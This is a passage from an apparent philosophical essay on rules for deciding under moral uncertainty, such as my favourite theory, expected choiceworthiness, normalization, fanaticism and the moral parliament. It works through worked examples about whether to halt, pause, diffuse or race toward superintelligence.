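However, the earlier problem returns if the plans have many versions. Suppose the planner's longtermist credence is divided equally among three views that favour halts of forty, fifty and sixty years. No single halt then has more than about 13% of the planner's credence behind it, so the late pause wins with 30%, even if all three views rank every halt above it. This would happen often, because a real planner can always vary a plan's length or strictness.

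### Blindness to stakes

Neither rule accounts for how much better one plan is than another. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The full dose would restore the chimpanzee to perfect health, which scores 100, but bring the woman only to 50. Half a dose each would bring both to 49. Susan is sure that welfare simply adds up, but she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees count as much as people and that they don't count at all.

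| Susan's choice | Value if chimpanzees don't count | Value if they count equally |
|---|---|---|
| All to the woman | 50 | 50 |
| Half each | 49 | 98 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the dose loses one or two points, whichever view is true, while giving all of it to either patient risks losing fifty. Yet both rules forbid Susan to split it, because splitting isn't the best choice on either view. Likewise, if the person-affecting view ranked the race just above the late pause, no view in the example would rank the late pause first, and neither rule could choose it, whatever the planner's credences.

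Susan's case is unusually clear because both of her theories measure welfare in the same units. In the low-risk version of the AI example, My Favourite Theory recommends the halt, which raises the chance of survival by one percentage point compared with the race but cuts life expectancy from 1,372 years to 426. Although the living may seem to have more at stake, a longtermist would answer that one percentage point of humanity's whole future is worth millions of years of delay. Gustafsson points out that objecting to the rule because it ignores stakes presupposes an exchange rate between one theory's units and another's, which moral theories don't normally provide.

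He has nevertheless given up the rule he once defended, because of an argument that doesn't depend on an exchange rate. Suppose a planner is evenly split between two moral views and expects to read a new argument that will move her ten percentage points towards one of them, though she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a bold plan, worth 5 on the view she has moved towards and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. My favourite theory requires her to choose the bold plan whichever view she moves towards.

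Now suppose the first view is true. By her own estimate, the argument then has a 60% chance of favouring it, so her policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, on that view. Always compromising would be worth 4. The same sum applies if the second view is true. She therefore knows in advance that her policy does worse than compromising by the standards of every view she takes seriously. (This happens whenever the expected shift is smaller than 25 points.)

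The options in this case depend on what she reads, which is a little odd, but Gustafsson gets the same result in a longer case without that feature. She could avoid the loss by deciding on the compromise beforehand and sticking to it, but she would then be ignoring new moral evidence.

The "my favourite option" rule fails in the same way, and so do several more elaborate rules that avoid fixed exchange rates between theories. A planner who averages the theories' scores avoids the problem as long as she keeps the same exchange rates throughout, even if she chose them arbitrarily. Gustafsson sees only one other solution, which is to be certain of one moral theory, and he admits that this is little help to people who are uncertain.

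## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, is the rule of averaging across views. If the planner has credence *P*(*T*ᵢ) in view *T*ᵢ, and *CW*ᵢ(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of plan *A* on that view, the plan's expected choiceworthiness is

*EC*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*T*ᵢ) × *CW*ᵢ(*A*),

where Σ means adding up over all the views. She chooses the plan with the highest total. Susan, the doctor with one dose and two patients, would get 73.5 for splitting the dose and 50 for giving it all to either patient, so MEC permits the compromise that the simpler rules forbade.

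The rule is modeled on expected utility theory, the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way. People don't use separate decision rules for uncertainty about biology, history and the weather, so anyone who wants a separate rule for morality has to explain why. Mathematical truths couldn't have been otherwise, but it still makes sense to assign them probabilities. For example, someone who has never worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins $1 if the digit is 7. So even if moral truths also couldn't have been otherwise, that doesn't justify a separate rule.

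The analogy is a good reason to average, but it doesn't supply a scale for doing so. A gambler measures every outcome in her own utility, whereas the planner has four views, each with its own units for valuing the plans.

### Life-years as a common unit

Some views do seem to share a unit. When two theories differ only about who counts, it is natural to assume that they put the same value on anyone who counts under both. MacAskill and colleagues give an example very close to the dispute between Ana and Ben, comparing a utilitarian who counts only people alive now with one who counts everybody. Both give the same value to a year of life for a person alive now, and the second adds other people's years to the total.

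Suppose that surviving the AI transition would lead to 10¹⁶ future lives of 80 years each. That is 8 × 10¹⁷ life-years, or about as many as a population of one billion would live on Earth over the next 800 million years. In the worked example, the halt has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the late pause has an 85% chance. On the longtermist view, the halt is better by 5% of the total, or 4 × 10¹⁶ life-years. On the person-affecting view, the late pause is better by 615 years for each of eight billion people, or about 4.9 × 10¹² life-years.

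If these are the only two views in play, and the planner's credence in the longtermist one is *p*, she should halt when

*p* × 4 × 10¹⁶ > (1 − *p*) × 4.9 × 10¹²,

which means when *p* is above about 0.012%, or one in 8,000. With the 10²³ future lives that Barnett mentions, the threshold drops to about one in 80 billion.

The problem with MEC here is that our planner's credence in longtermism makes almost no difference. Her credence is 40%, and it isn't strange to let a 40% chance of a huge loss decide the matter. But MEC would still require a halt if she were 99.9% sure that only living people count, and nearly certain that the halt would deprive everyone alive of centuries of life.

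This is fanaticism, where a very improbable view or outcome controls a decision because its stakes would be enormous. Longtermism is only one source. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but spends nearly all her time and money on relieving their possible suffering because there are about 10¹⁹ of them.

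Her behaviour seems wrong to most people, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not certain that it is, or that a reasonable rule could avoid it. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that any rule that avoids fanaticism must be timid, meaning that at some point it must refuse to accept a minuscule drop in the chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. A supporter of the halt could reasonably say that timidity about humanity's survival is worse than fanaticism.

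### Proposed cures for fanaticism

MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. Going to church has some tiny chance of leading to an infinitely good heaven, and decision theorists have no agreed way to stop that chance from outweighing every other consideration. MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will also solve it for moral uncertainty. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, tries each of the leading solutions and finds that they work badly when applied to moral uncertainty.

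A ceiling on the value of outcomes would prevent any view from having astronomical stakes, but the planner can't impose one on views in which value is unbounded. To a total utilitarian, for example, an extra happy person matters just as much however many others there are. To be safe from fanaticism, the planner would need to have zero credence in every such view, and it is hard to see what could justify that.

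She could instead apply the ceiling to her own attitude to risk. Baker describes an agent with 99.999% credence in a moderate view and 0.001% in a fanatical one.

| Option | Moderate view | Fanatical view | Expected choiceworthiness | After the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | About 10 | About 10 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 | About 15 | About 5 |

MEC selects the second option, even though she is almost certain it is worse. The last column shows the average after converting each score *x* to 100 × tanh(*x*/100), a formula that leaves small scores nearly unchanged but never exceeds 100. The first option now has a much higher average.

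The ceiling causes problems when all the stakes are high. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 on a view with 49% credence, another is worth 10,000 on a view with 51%, and each is worth nothing on the other view. A ceiling of 100 reduces both large scores to 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49, although ten times as much depends on the first. In the AI example, the living have trillions of life-years at stake and future people have tens of thousands of times more. The planner's choice of ceiling would largely determine which plan she chose.

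She should also doubt whether so much caution is appropriate. If she averages over those doubts too, the fanatical option regains its advantage, because the stakes are far higher under ordinary MEC than under the version with a ceiling. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) contrasts fanatics about risk with people who ignore any risk below, say, one in a trillion. A planner who averages over both attitudes will probably end up siding with the fanatics. Baker sees a possible escape in denying that there is any further rule for people who doubt their decision rule. On this view, they should follow the correct rule whether or not they know which it is. Defenders of MEC would find this position uncomfortable, because they reject the same answer when the doubts are about morality.

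Another kind of caution gives less weight to unlikely good outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, an agent might treat a probability *p* as if it were *p*², so that a 1% chance counts as one in 10,000. Applying this to the two views above raises the threshold for halting from 0.012% to about 1.1%. A planner who is 99.9% sure of the person-affecting view would no longer halt, but one who is 98% sure still would. If there could be 10²³ future lives, the threshold with the same weighting would fall to about one in 285,000.

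No weighting can stop this if every small probability keeps some weight, because a view with high enough stakes will always overcome its low weight. Rounding the smallest probabilities down to zero would stop it, but that would be a bad policy for someone in charge of superintelligence. Baker points out that an agent who did this would treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain prize of one penny as a free penny.

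Some philosophers would ignore only the possibilities that we know to be false. If a mugger promises you astronomical rewards in another world in exchange for your wallet, you know he is lying and can keep the wallet. But nobody knows in the same way that longtermism is false, and Baker gives it as an example of a high-stakes view that this rule would not exclude.

MacAskill and colleagues believe that choiceworthiness has a scale independent of any theory. If so, for every theory there is an amplified version that ranks all options the same way but makes every difference a thousand or a million times as important. Ordinary moral argument can hardly rule out the amplified versions, since their verdicts match the original's in every case.

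For the AI planner, this undermines the argument for the halt as well as the cure. Suppose she moves one percentage point of credence to a version of the person-affecting view on which everything matters a million times as much. That point adds 4.9 × 10¹⁶ to the case for the late pause, while her 40% credence in longtermism adds 1.6 × 10¹⁶ to the case for the halt. An amplified longtermism could reverse the result again. MacAskill and colleagues think she should use intuition and argument to decide how much credence each version deserves, as she would with any moral question. But few people have intuitions about whether morality as a whole matters a million times more than they thought.

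The last group of fixes replaces the average. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, prove that MEC is fanatical to the highest degree they define. Their example is a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one person. The left room has a 50% chance of containing four people and is otherwise empty. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1% credence in a theory of strict duties, which scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The averages are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory it is almost sure of favors the left.

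Szabo and colleagues suggest either dropping the most extreme scores before averaging or choosing the option with the highest median. With the rescaled scores in the worked example, the late pause has the highest median, 75, followed by the race with 60, diffusion with 50 and the halt with 0. The median has a serious flaw, because once any view has more than half of the planner's credence, every plan's median score is that view's score, and the rule becomes "my favourite theory".

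In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins attributes both fanaticism and the difficulty of comparing units to MEC's use of the value each theory assigns to a plan. The planner could instead consider how much she would want the plan if the theory were true. These wants all belong to one person, so they share a common scale. Few people could want 10²³ lives ten million times as much as 10¹⁶, which would limit the influence of the largest numbers. But this would not protect a planner who did want them in that proportion.

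None of these remedies for fanaticism works in every case. Baker takes this as a reason to prefer rules that were never fanatical, such as "my favourite theory", but that rule takes no account of the stakes. The planner has one more option, which she may need anyway because there is no obvious way to convert what two of her views value into life-years.

### Giving each view an equal say

Nobody can say how many life-years a national victory or a violated right is worth, and even closely related theories can lack a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarians with prioritarians, who favour the worse off. Suppose a drug would give a patient nine more years of life. A utilitarian values that gain at 9 at any age. If the patient is 16, a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length values the gain at √25 − √16, or 1, which suggests that one prioritarian point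 equals nine utilitarian points. If the patient is 64, the prioritarian value is about 0.54, which suggests a rate of about 17, so no single exchange rate fits both cases.

Normalization is a way to proceed without a true rate. The planner rescales the views so that each has an equal say for a given credence, then maximizes expected choiceworthiness with the rescaled scores. The simplest method is to give every view the same range, as the worked table did. The late pause, for example, then gets

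0.40 × 75 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.15 × 50 = 76.5.

Range normalization uses only the best and worst options, which can give some views too much influence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian view whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1% in an absolutist view on which every act is simply permitted or forbidden. If both views get the same range over all possible acts, lying is as bad on the absolutist view as that agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

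They prefer instead to equalize the variance, a measure of how widely a view's scores are spread around their average. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends the same method. To apply it, the planner subtracts each view's average score from its scores and divides the results by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A view like Sophie's absolutism, with nearly all its scores at the two extremes, has a large standard deviation for its range, so this method reduces its influence.

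A geometric argument also supports using variance. A view that is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from complete indifference. If we plot the scores as a point in space, with one dimension for each option, the distance to the nearest point where all the scores are equal is proportional to the standard deviation. Views with equal variance therefore have equal influence by this measure.

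In the worked example the two methods agree.

| Method | Halt | Late pause | Diffusion | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, original credences | 40 | 76.5 | 71.9 | 52.8 |
| Variance, original credences | −0.49 | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| Range, equal credences | 25 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 64 |
| Variance, equal credences | −0.87 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

With the original credences, the late pause wins by either method. Only the person-affecting view ranks it first, but longtermists rank it second and no view ranks it last. If the planner gives all four views 25%, diffusion wins, mostly because the libertarian view, which strongly favours it, gains ten points of credence and longtermism loses fifteen. The halt comes last in every row, even though it needed a credence of only 0.012% under the life-years calculation.

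Normalization prevents fanaticism by discarding differences in how much is at stake under each theory. Baker illustrates the drawback with someone who divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's view that the rich must give away much of their wealth to people in desperate need and the view of Dudeism, a mock religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, that people should take it easy. Far more seems to be at stake if Singer is right, but normalization gives the two views equal influence.

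The AI example contains an equally odd assumption. With a common range, 100 points on the person-affecting view stand for 4.9 × 10¹² life-years, while 100 points on the longtermist view stand for 1.6 × 10¹⁷. The planner therefore treats a year of a living person's life as about 33,000 times as valuable on the person-affecting view as on the longtermist view, although the two views don't disagree about living people.

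MacAskill and colleagues would object to this, because they recommend normalization only for views that can't be compared. They consider normalizing in stages, where the planner would first combine the two views that share a unit into a single block with 70% credence. The block's scores would be almost identical to the longtermist scores, because future people so greatly outnumber the living. Normalizing the block by range against the national and libertarian views then gives the halt a score of 70 and the late pause 69.

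They reject this procedure because raising one's credence in a view can make the top-ranked option on that view do worse. They tentatively prefer to rescale comparable views by one shared factor and then weight each view by its own credence. If the longtermist scores run from 0 to 100, the person-affecting scores then differ by only about 0.003 points, and the late pause comes first with 46.5, followed by diffusion with 42.5 and the halt with 40. So the late pause does well under several methods, but its lead over the halt depends on a technical choice that even supporters of MEC are unsure about.

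### How an option nobody wants can change the choice

Suppose an adviser adds a fifth plan, a reckless race with a 90% risk of catastrophe. Longtermists and people who count only the living think it is the worst plan, and we can stipulate that it ties with the halt for last place on the national and libertarian views. It therefore scores 0 on every view and nobody would choose it, but adding it changes the scores of the other plans.

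| View | Credence | Halt | Late pause | Diffusion | Race | Reckless race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 40% | 100 | 93.8 | 87.5 | 75 | 0 |
| Person-affecting | 30% | 28.9 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 0 |
| Partialist (national) | 15% | 0 | 60 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Libertarian | 15% | 0 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 48.7 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 83.1 | 0 |

Diffusion now beats the late pause by 87.1 to 84.0. The chances of survival used to range over 20 percentage points, from 70% to 90%, and now range over 80, so each percentage point is worth only a quarter as much on the longtermist scale. Longtermists still prefer the late pause to diffusion because its chance of survival is five percentage points higher, but this preference is now worth only 2.5 points, down from 10. The libertarian preference for diffusion is still worth 7.5 points because the reckless race didn't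 widen the libertarian range. Variance normalization also switches to diffusion, by about 0.68 to 0.60.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same fault in a case about charity. A grant-maker who is unsure whether animals count morally is choosing between cash for poor communities, a campaign for veganism, and the eradication of a disease that harms people and some animals. A fourth applicant then proposes injecting rats with random chemicals in case one of them cures migraine. Surely this application shouldn't affect the choice among the other three projects. But under range normalization, with Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's scores and equal credences, it changes the choice from disease eradication to cash transfers.

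They suggest normalizing only over undominated plans. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every view and better on at least one. The late pause, for example, dominates the reckless race. If the planner deletes dominated plans before she normalizes, the reckless race has no effect and the late pause wins again with 76.5.

This is a sensible repair, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the patriot believes that recklessness would guarantee victory and gives the reckless race 101 points, one more than the ordinary race. No plan now dominates the reckless race, so it stays in the calculation. It gets only 15, but its presence makes diffusion win again, by about 87.0 to 83.9. A one-point change in how one view scores a hopeless plan has decided which serious plan the planner should follow. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on such methods, notes that every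 normalization of this general kind depends on irrelevant alternatives unless it makes one view a dictator.

Another difficulty with variance normalization is that its results depend on how the planner divides up the options. If she lists two versions of the race that differ only in their paperwork, the late pause's lead over diffusion shrinks from 0.12 to 0.07. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, so the two versions count as half an option each. This works well for copies, but it is less clear what size to give a forty-year halt when a fifty-year halt is already on the list.

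Normalizing over every conceivable option, instead of only those available, would keep the normalization from depending on which options are available. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively advise against it because nobody knows how a view's scores are distributed over all conceivable options. They accept that the choice may change when someone adds or removes an option, because they are only looking for a fair way to decide when there is no true exchange rate between moral views.

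Their reply creates a problem that they don't discuss when they give it. Averaging escapes Gustafsson's argument against "my favourite theory" only if the planner keeps her exchange rates fixed, not if she recalculates them for every menu. She would do better to set the rates once, using a list of plans she considers serious, and keep them when the list changes. The rates would still be somewhat arbitrary, but an adviser couldn't change her decision by proposing an absurd plan.

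### Views that only rank or forbid

MEC requires the sizes of the gaps between plans, but some views only rank the plans. For these views, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule from voting theory. A plan's Borda score on a view is the number of plans ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. If a libertarian view ranks diffusion first, then the race, the late pause and the halt, their scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3 respectively.

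If all four views gave only their rankings, the planner would weight the Borda scores by credence and get 1.3 for the late pause, 0.2 for diffusion, −0.6 for the halt and −0.9 for the race. This discards how strongly each view prefers one option to another. The person-affecting view barely distinguishes the late pause, diffusion and the race, but in the Borda scores the small gaps between them count as much as the huge gap between the race and the halt.

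When some views only rank the options and others score them, the planner can scale the Borda scores from the rankings to the same variance as the other scores, then average them all. If the libertarian view is treated as a ranking and the other three views keep their scores, the late pause still scores higher than diffusion, about 0.35 to 0.30.

Absolute prohibitions need different treatment, since a score of minus infinity makes it impossible to compare the plans. Suppose a halt would require jailing innocent researchers, and an absolutist holds that no number of lives saved could justify this. One way to avoid an infinite score, which MacAskill and colleagues suggest, is to assume that the absolutist agrees with everyone else about how bad jailing the innocent is, but thinks saving lives has only infinitesimal value by comparison. The prohibition then has an ordinary, finite weight. The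 absolutist's ranking also fits a second reading, on which the absolutist agrees with everyone else about the value of a life and thinks jailing the innocent is infinitely bad. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this second reading seems more plausible, and propose dividing one's credence between the two.

Their other suggestion is to treat the prohibition as a ranking, with the forbidden plans at the bottom. Suppose the planner divides her credence between longtermism and a view that forbids the halt and ranks all other plans equally. If both views are scored on the same range, the halt gets 100 on the first view and 0 on the second, while the late pause gets 75 and 100. She should then halt once her credence in longtermism exceeds 80%. This keeps a small credence in absolutism from controlling every decision, but an absolutist would answer that a prohibition is no longer absolute if she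 may break it when she is more than 80% confident in another view.

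## The moral parliament

Averaging across views requires a common scale, and the choice of plan can depend on how the planner builds it. In a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) suggested a method that does not need one. The planner imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain for each other's support and then vote, and she acts on the result.

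Bostrom's example is someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would usually get their way, but the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on most issues to win the few they care about most. This person might donate part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom, who had been working on the problem with Toby Ord, offered the model as a metaphor that seemed roughly right but left a lot unspecified. Newberry and Ord filled in many of the details in 2021.

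### How the delegates vote

With the credences in the worked table, a parliament of 100 would have 40 longtermists, 30 delegates who count only living people, 15 patriots and 15 libertarians. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Then each delegate votes for one option.

The delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. In fact there is no lottery, and the planner takes the option with the most votes. Bostrom's post already included this trick.

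The trick protects minorities. If the delegates knew that the plan with the most votes would win, any majority could ignore the rest. The 60 delegates who rank the halt last could agree on the race, which they all much prefer to a halt, and the longtermists would get their worst plan. If the delegates expect a lottery, 40 votes for the halt mean a 40% chance of a halt, so the others have a reason to offer the longtermists something in exchange for those votes. But a real lottery would sometimes pick a plan that hardly anyone supports, so the planner doesn't hold one. Real legislators would eventually notice the deception, but the planner can stipulate that imaginary ones don't.

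### The vote on the worked example

Suppose the delegates make no deals and all vote for their favourite plans. They then expect a 40% chance of the halt, 30% of the late pause, and 15% each of diffusion and the race. On the longtermist scale, this lottery is worth

0.40 × 100 + 0.30 × 75 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.15 × 0 = 70.

The same calculation for the other views gives the third column of the table.

| View | Delegates | Lottery | Halt | Late pause | Diffusion | Race |
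|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 40 | 70 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Person-affecting | 30 | 59 | 0 | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Partialist (national) | 15 | 40.5 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Libertarian | 15 | 39 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 60 |

The late pause is the only plan that all four groups prefer to the lottery. Every group except the longtermists also prefers diffusion to the lottery, but the longtermists get 50 from diffusion and 70 from the lottery. Each comparison uses scores from only one row, so the planner never has to convert one view's scores into another's. Multiplying all the longtermist scores by a million would not change any group's preferences.

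The parliament improves on "my favourite theory" here only if deals are binding. If the other 60 delegates vote for the late pause, the longtermists can go back to voting for the halt and expect 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 75, or 85, instead of 75. The patriots and the libertarians would also gain by breaking the deal while everyone else kept it. If all three groups broke it, they would be back at the lottery. The planner would then count the votes and choose the halt, which won 40 of them, although 60 delegates rank it last.

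The delegates can also invent new plans. Suppose the longtermists propose a longer late pause, worth 80 to them, 90 to the person-affecting delegates, 55 to the patriots and 45 to the libertarians. Everyone prefers this to the lottery too. The voting rule doesn't determine which of the two pauses they should agree on, so they need a theory of bargaining, such as the Nash solution, to choose between them.

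Different credences would make agreement harder. If each view had 25 delegates, the libertarians would refuse the late pause, because it is worth 50 to them and the lottery is worth 52.5. No other plan would satisfy everyone either. But the longtermists and the patriots could agree to join the person-affecting delegates in voting for the late pause, while the libertarians voted for diffusion. Every group would then expect to do better than under the original lottery, including the libertarians, who would expect 62.5. The planner would choose the late pause, with 75 votes, so the deception that is meant to protect minorities would leave the libertarians with 50, less than the original lottery was worth to them.

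### Comparison with averaging

Longtermists have 40 votes whether the future could hold 10¹⁶ people or 10²³, so they can't take over the decision by citing larger numbers. Splitting longtermism into several versions makes no difference either, as long as their delegates vote the same way. A plan that nobody votes for has no effect on the lottery, so including the reckless race, which changed the result under range normalization, doesn't change it here when every view ranks the race at or near the bottom.

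The reckless race is no longer harmless if the patriots rank it first, even by one point. On the original longtermist scale, where the ordinary race scores 0, a 90% risk of catastrophe scores −300. A 15% chance of that lowers the lottery's value to the longtermists from 70 to 25. They would then accept diffusion, as would every other group. So the patriots could gain concessions from the longtermists by pretending to favour the reckless race. Newberry and Ord suggest that the planner can rule out such problems by stipulation, since the delegates are imaginary. She can, but the more she stipulates, the less the result depends on negotiation.

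Newberry and Ord think the parliament is especially good at finding compromises. Their example is Kira, who is ordering dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and want the pork pie. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams and want linguine with clams, and 10 care about all animals and want lentil curry. The last 20 object only to pork. Under "my favourite theory", Kira orders the pie. Under "my favourite option", she orders the linguine, which 50 delegates consider permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry because nobody strongly objects to it, though they admit the example lacks the detail needed for a formal verdict.

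Newberry and Ord also argue more generally that a parliament could select a compromise that averaging would reject. Suppose one plan scores 100 on the first view and 10 on the second, another plan scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 50 on both. Whatever weights the planner gives the views, one of the first two plans averages at least 55, so averaging never selects the compromise.

However, their preferred version of the parliament would not, if the delegates judge a lottery by its average result. With equal credences, the lottery between the extreme plans is worth 55 to each side, so both would turn down a compromise worth 50. Both would accept one worth 70 if each view had between a third and two thirds of the delegates, but averaging these scores by credence selects that compromise over the same range. The parliament would do better than averaging here only if the delegates disliked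 gambling. That may be reasonable when an extreme plan is barely tolerable to one side, but it is a further assumption.

### Cycles and bundles

Newberry and Ord regard the possibility of cycles as a major theoretical defect. In the worked example, the late pause would win a vote against any other single plan. But if the planner instead had 20% credence in each of the longtermist and person-affecting views and 30% in each of the national and libertarian ones, the late pause would beat diffusion by 70 votes to 30, diffusion would beat the race by the same margin, and the race would beat the late pause by 60 to 40. If she then compared the plans two at a time and dropped the loser, an adviser who controlled the order could get any of the three chosen.

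*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) connects this kind of trouble to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a voting system always respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options never depends on a third. Arrow proved that such a system must be a dictatorship unless it uses chance, which creates other problems. Newberry and Ord see cycles as almost a necessary consequence of avoiding fanaticism, since Beckstead's work suggests that any approach will be reckless, timid or inconsistent across choices.

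Separate votes can also leave every view worse off. Suppose there are three equally credible views and three measures. Each measure gives 1 point to two of the views and takes 3 points from the third, and a different view loses each time. Each measure passes by two to one. Every view then gains 2 points and loses 3, which leaves it 1 point worse off than if all three measures had been rejected.

A single vote on the whole package would prevent this. The more decisions the planner combines, the fewer such mistakes she makes. At the extreme, she would hold one vote on everything she might ever do. Newberry and Ord concede that nobody could work out the result of that vote. They recommend convening the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options are fairly well defined.

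This advice leaves a difficult case open for an AI planner, because the late pause requires developers to decide twice, first to continue until the capability exists and then to stop. In the low-risk version of the example, all four groups could agree on the late pause because they prefer it to the lottery. But once the capability exists, everyone except the longtermists would rather launch immediately. If the parliament voted again, it would cancel the pause by 60 to 40, after the longtermists had given up their votes for the halt, so they should accept the deal only if it binds later parliaments.

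The parliament's design is also unsettled. Supporters of averaging can appeal to expected utility theory, but political theory has no equally accepted design for a parliament. Newberry and Ord suggest that finding one might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They also show that the other rules can be described as parliaments. "My favourite theory" gives the largest party absolute power, and averaging has every delegate score every option honestly. A planner who decides to use a moral parliament therefore still has to make most of the choice between rules.

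### Deals made before the stakes are known

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem, about trades between possible worlds. People once thought that the universe might support unlimited computation, but physicists now think the limit is around 10¹²⁰ operations. Dai imagined a utilitarian and an egoist making a bet before anyone knew this. If the universe turned out to be small, the utilitarian would give the egoist everything he owned, $1 million. If it was vastly larger, the egoist would pay the utilitarian $100,000. The utilitarian would gladly accept, because he could do so much more good in the larger universe.

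Delegates in a moral parliament would have the same reason to trade votes. Suppose our planner thinks it equally likely that the future could hold 10¹⁶ people or 10²³. The longtermists could offer to give up all 40 of their seats if the smaller number is right, in exchange for ten extra seats if the larger one is. On their view this is a good trade, because the larger future has ten million times as many people. The other delegates have about as much at stake in either case, and they are as likely to gain 40 seats as to lose ten, so they would agree too.

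If the planner then learned that the smaller number was right, her parliament would contain no longtermists, even though 10¹⁶ future lives were at stake. Dai noticed that he was in a similar position. He still seemed to care about the astronomical waste that could occur in a small universe, although his delegates would have traded that concern away. He asked whether he should act as if his delegates had made the deal, and whether they should make such deals from now on.

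The first question is easier to dismiss, since a planner who never convened a parliament has no deal to honour. The second is harder to dismiss, because she is still uncertain about the size of the future and the risks of AI. She could forbid these trades by fixing each view's number of seats whatever the facts turn out to be. But she would then sometimes reject an arrangement even though every view she has any credence in prefers it.

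### A parliament in software

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises donors, has built a working version called the Moral Parliament Tool, which divides money among charitable projects. The user picks some worldviews, decides how many delegates each one gets, and chooses a rule for combining their judgments.

Each worldview is a set of numbers, mostly from 0 for no importance to 1 for full importance. They cover which creatures matter, whether future people count, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, what makes an outcome good, and how much risk is acceptable. Each of the 19 hypothetical projects has a scale, which is the value it would probably create if it succeeded and someone cared about all of its effects. The user can also set how its benefits are distributed and how likely it is to fail, backfire or succeed spectacularly. Suppose a project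 has a scale of 1,000 and 90% of its benefits go to future people. If nothing else differs, it scores 1,000 under a worldview that gives future people full weight and 100 under one that gives them none.

One example is a parliament meant to represent the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. In a 2019 survey of the movement, 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so utilitarians of various kinds got two thirds of the seats. The parliament considered nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes, and the results depended heavily on the rule it used.

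| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mixture of causes, with little for global health |
| Each view spends its own share, with or without bargaining | The widest mixture |

Another example, closer to AI strategy, is the imaginary Cassandra Fund, which raises public awareness of existential threats in order to get safety laws passed. With the default settings and equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it does badly under averaging, Nash bargaining and approval voting. Multiplying its scale by ten makes it a favourite under averaging and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. A factor of ten is tiny compared with the uncertainty about how many people the future could hold, so a donor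 using averaging in particular could reach almost any conclusion about such a fund.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its team struggled to agree on the numbers, and that the format may misrepresent deontologists, who care more about what is permissible than about how much value an act creates. The tool also deals with money, which is easier to divide than an AI strategy. A donor can satisfy several worldviews by giving each a share, but nobody can halt superintelligence in 40% of the world and race to it in the rest. The rules that produced the widest mixtures would be more useful for dividing a budget among campaigns than for choosing a plan.

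### Parliaments and the AI transition

No published parliament appears to have scored the halt, race, diffusion and late-pause plans against one another. The nearest is probably Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*, whose delegates favor different strategies for expanding the effective altruism movement, such as building a mass movement or a small elite devoted mainly to AI safety. Their options include AI safety videos and fellowships for people moving into the field. Rethink Priorities offer the tool as a template and do not endorse its results, because they had no reliable data on how well such projects work.

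Other writers have proposed using a parliament inside AI systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an AI agent that simulates delegates for utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue ethics and acts on their decision, but cautions that this would not guarantee that the agent was beneficial. Such a parliament would govern what an AI system does once it is built, but would not settle whether or when to build it.

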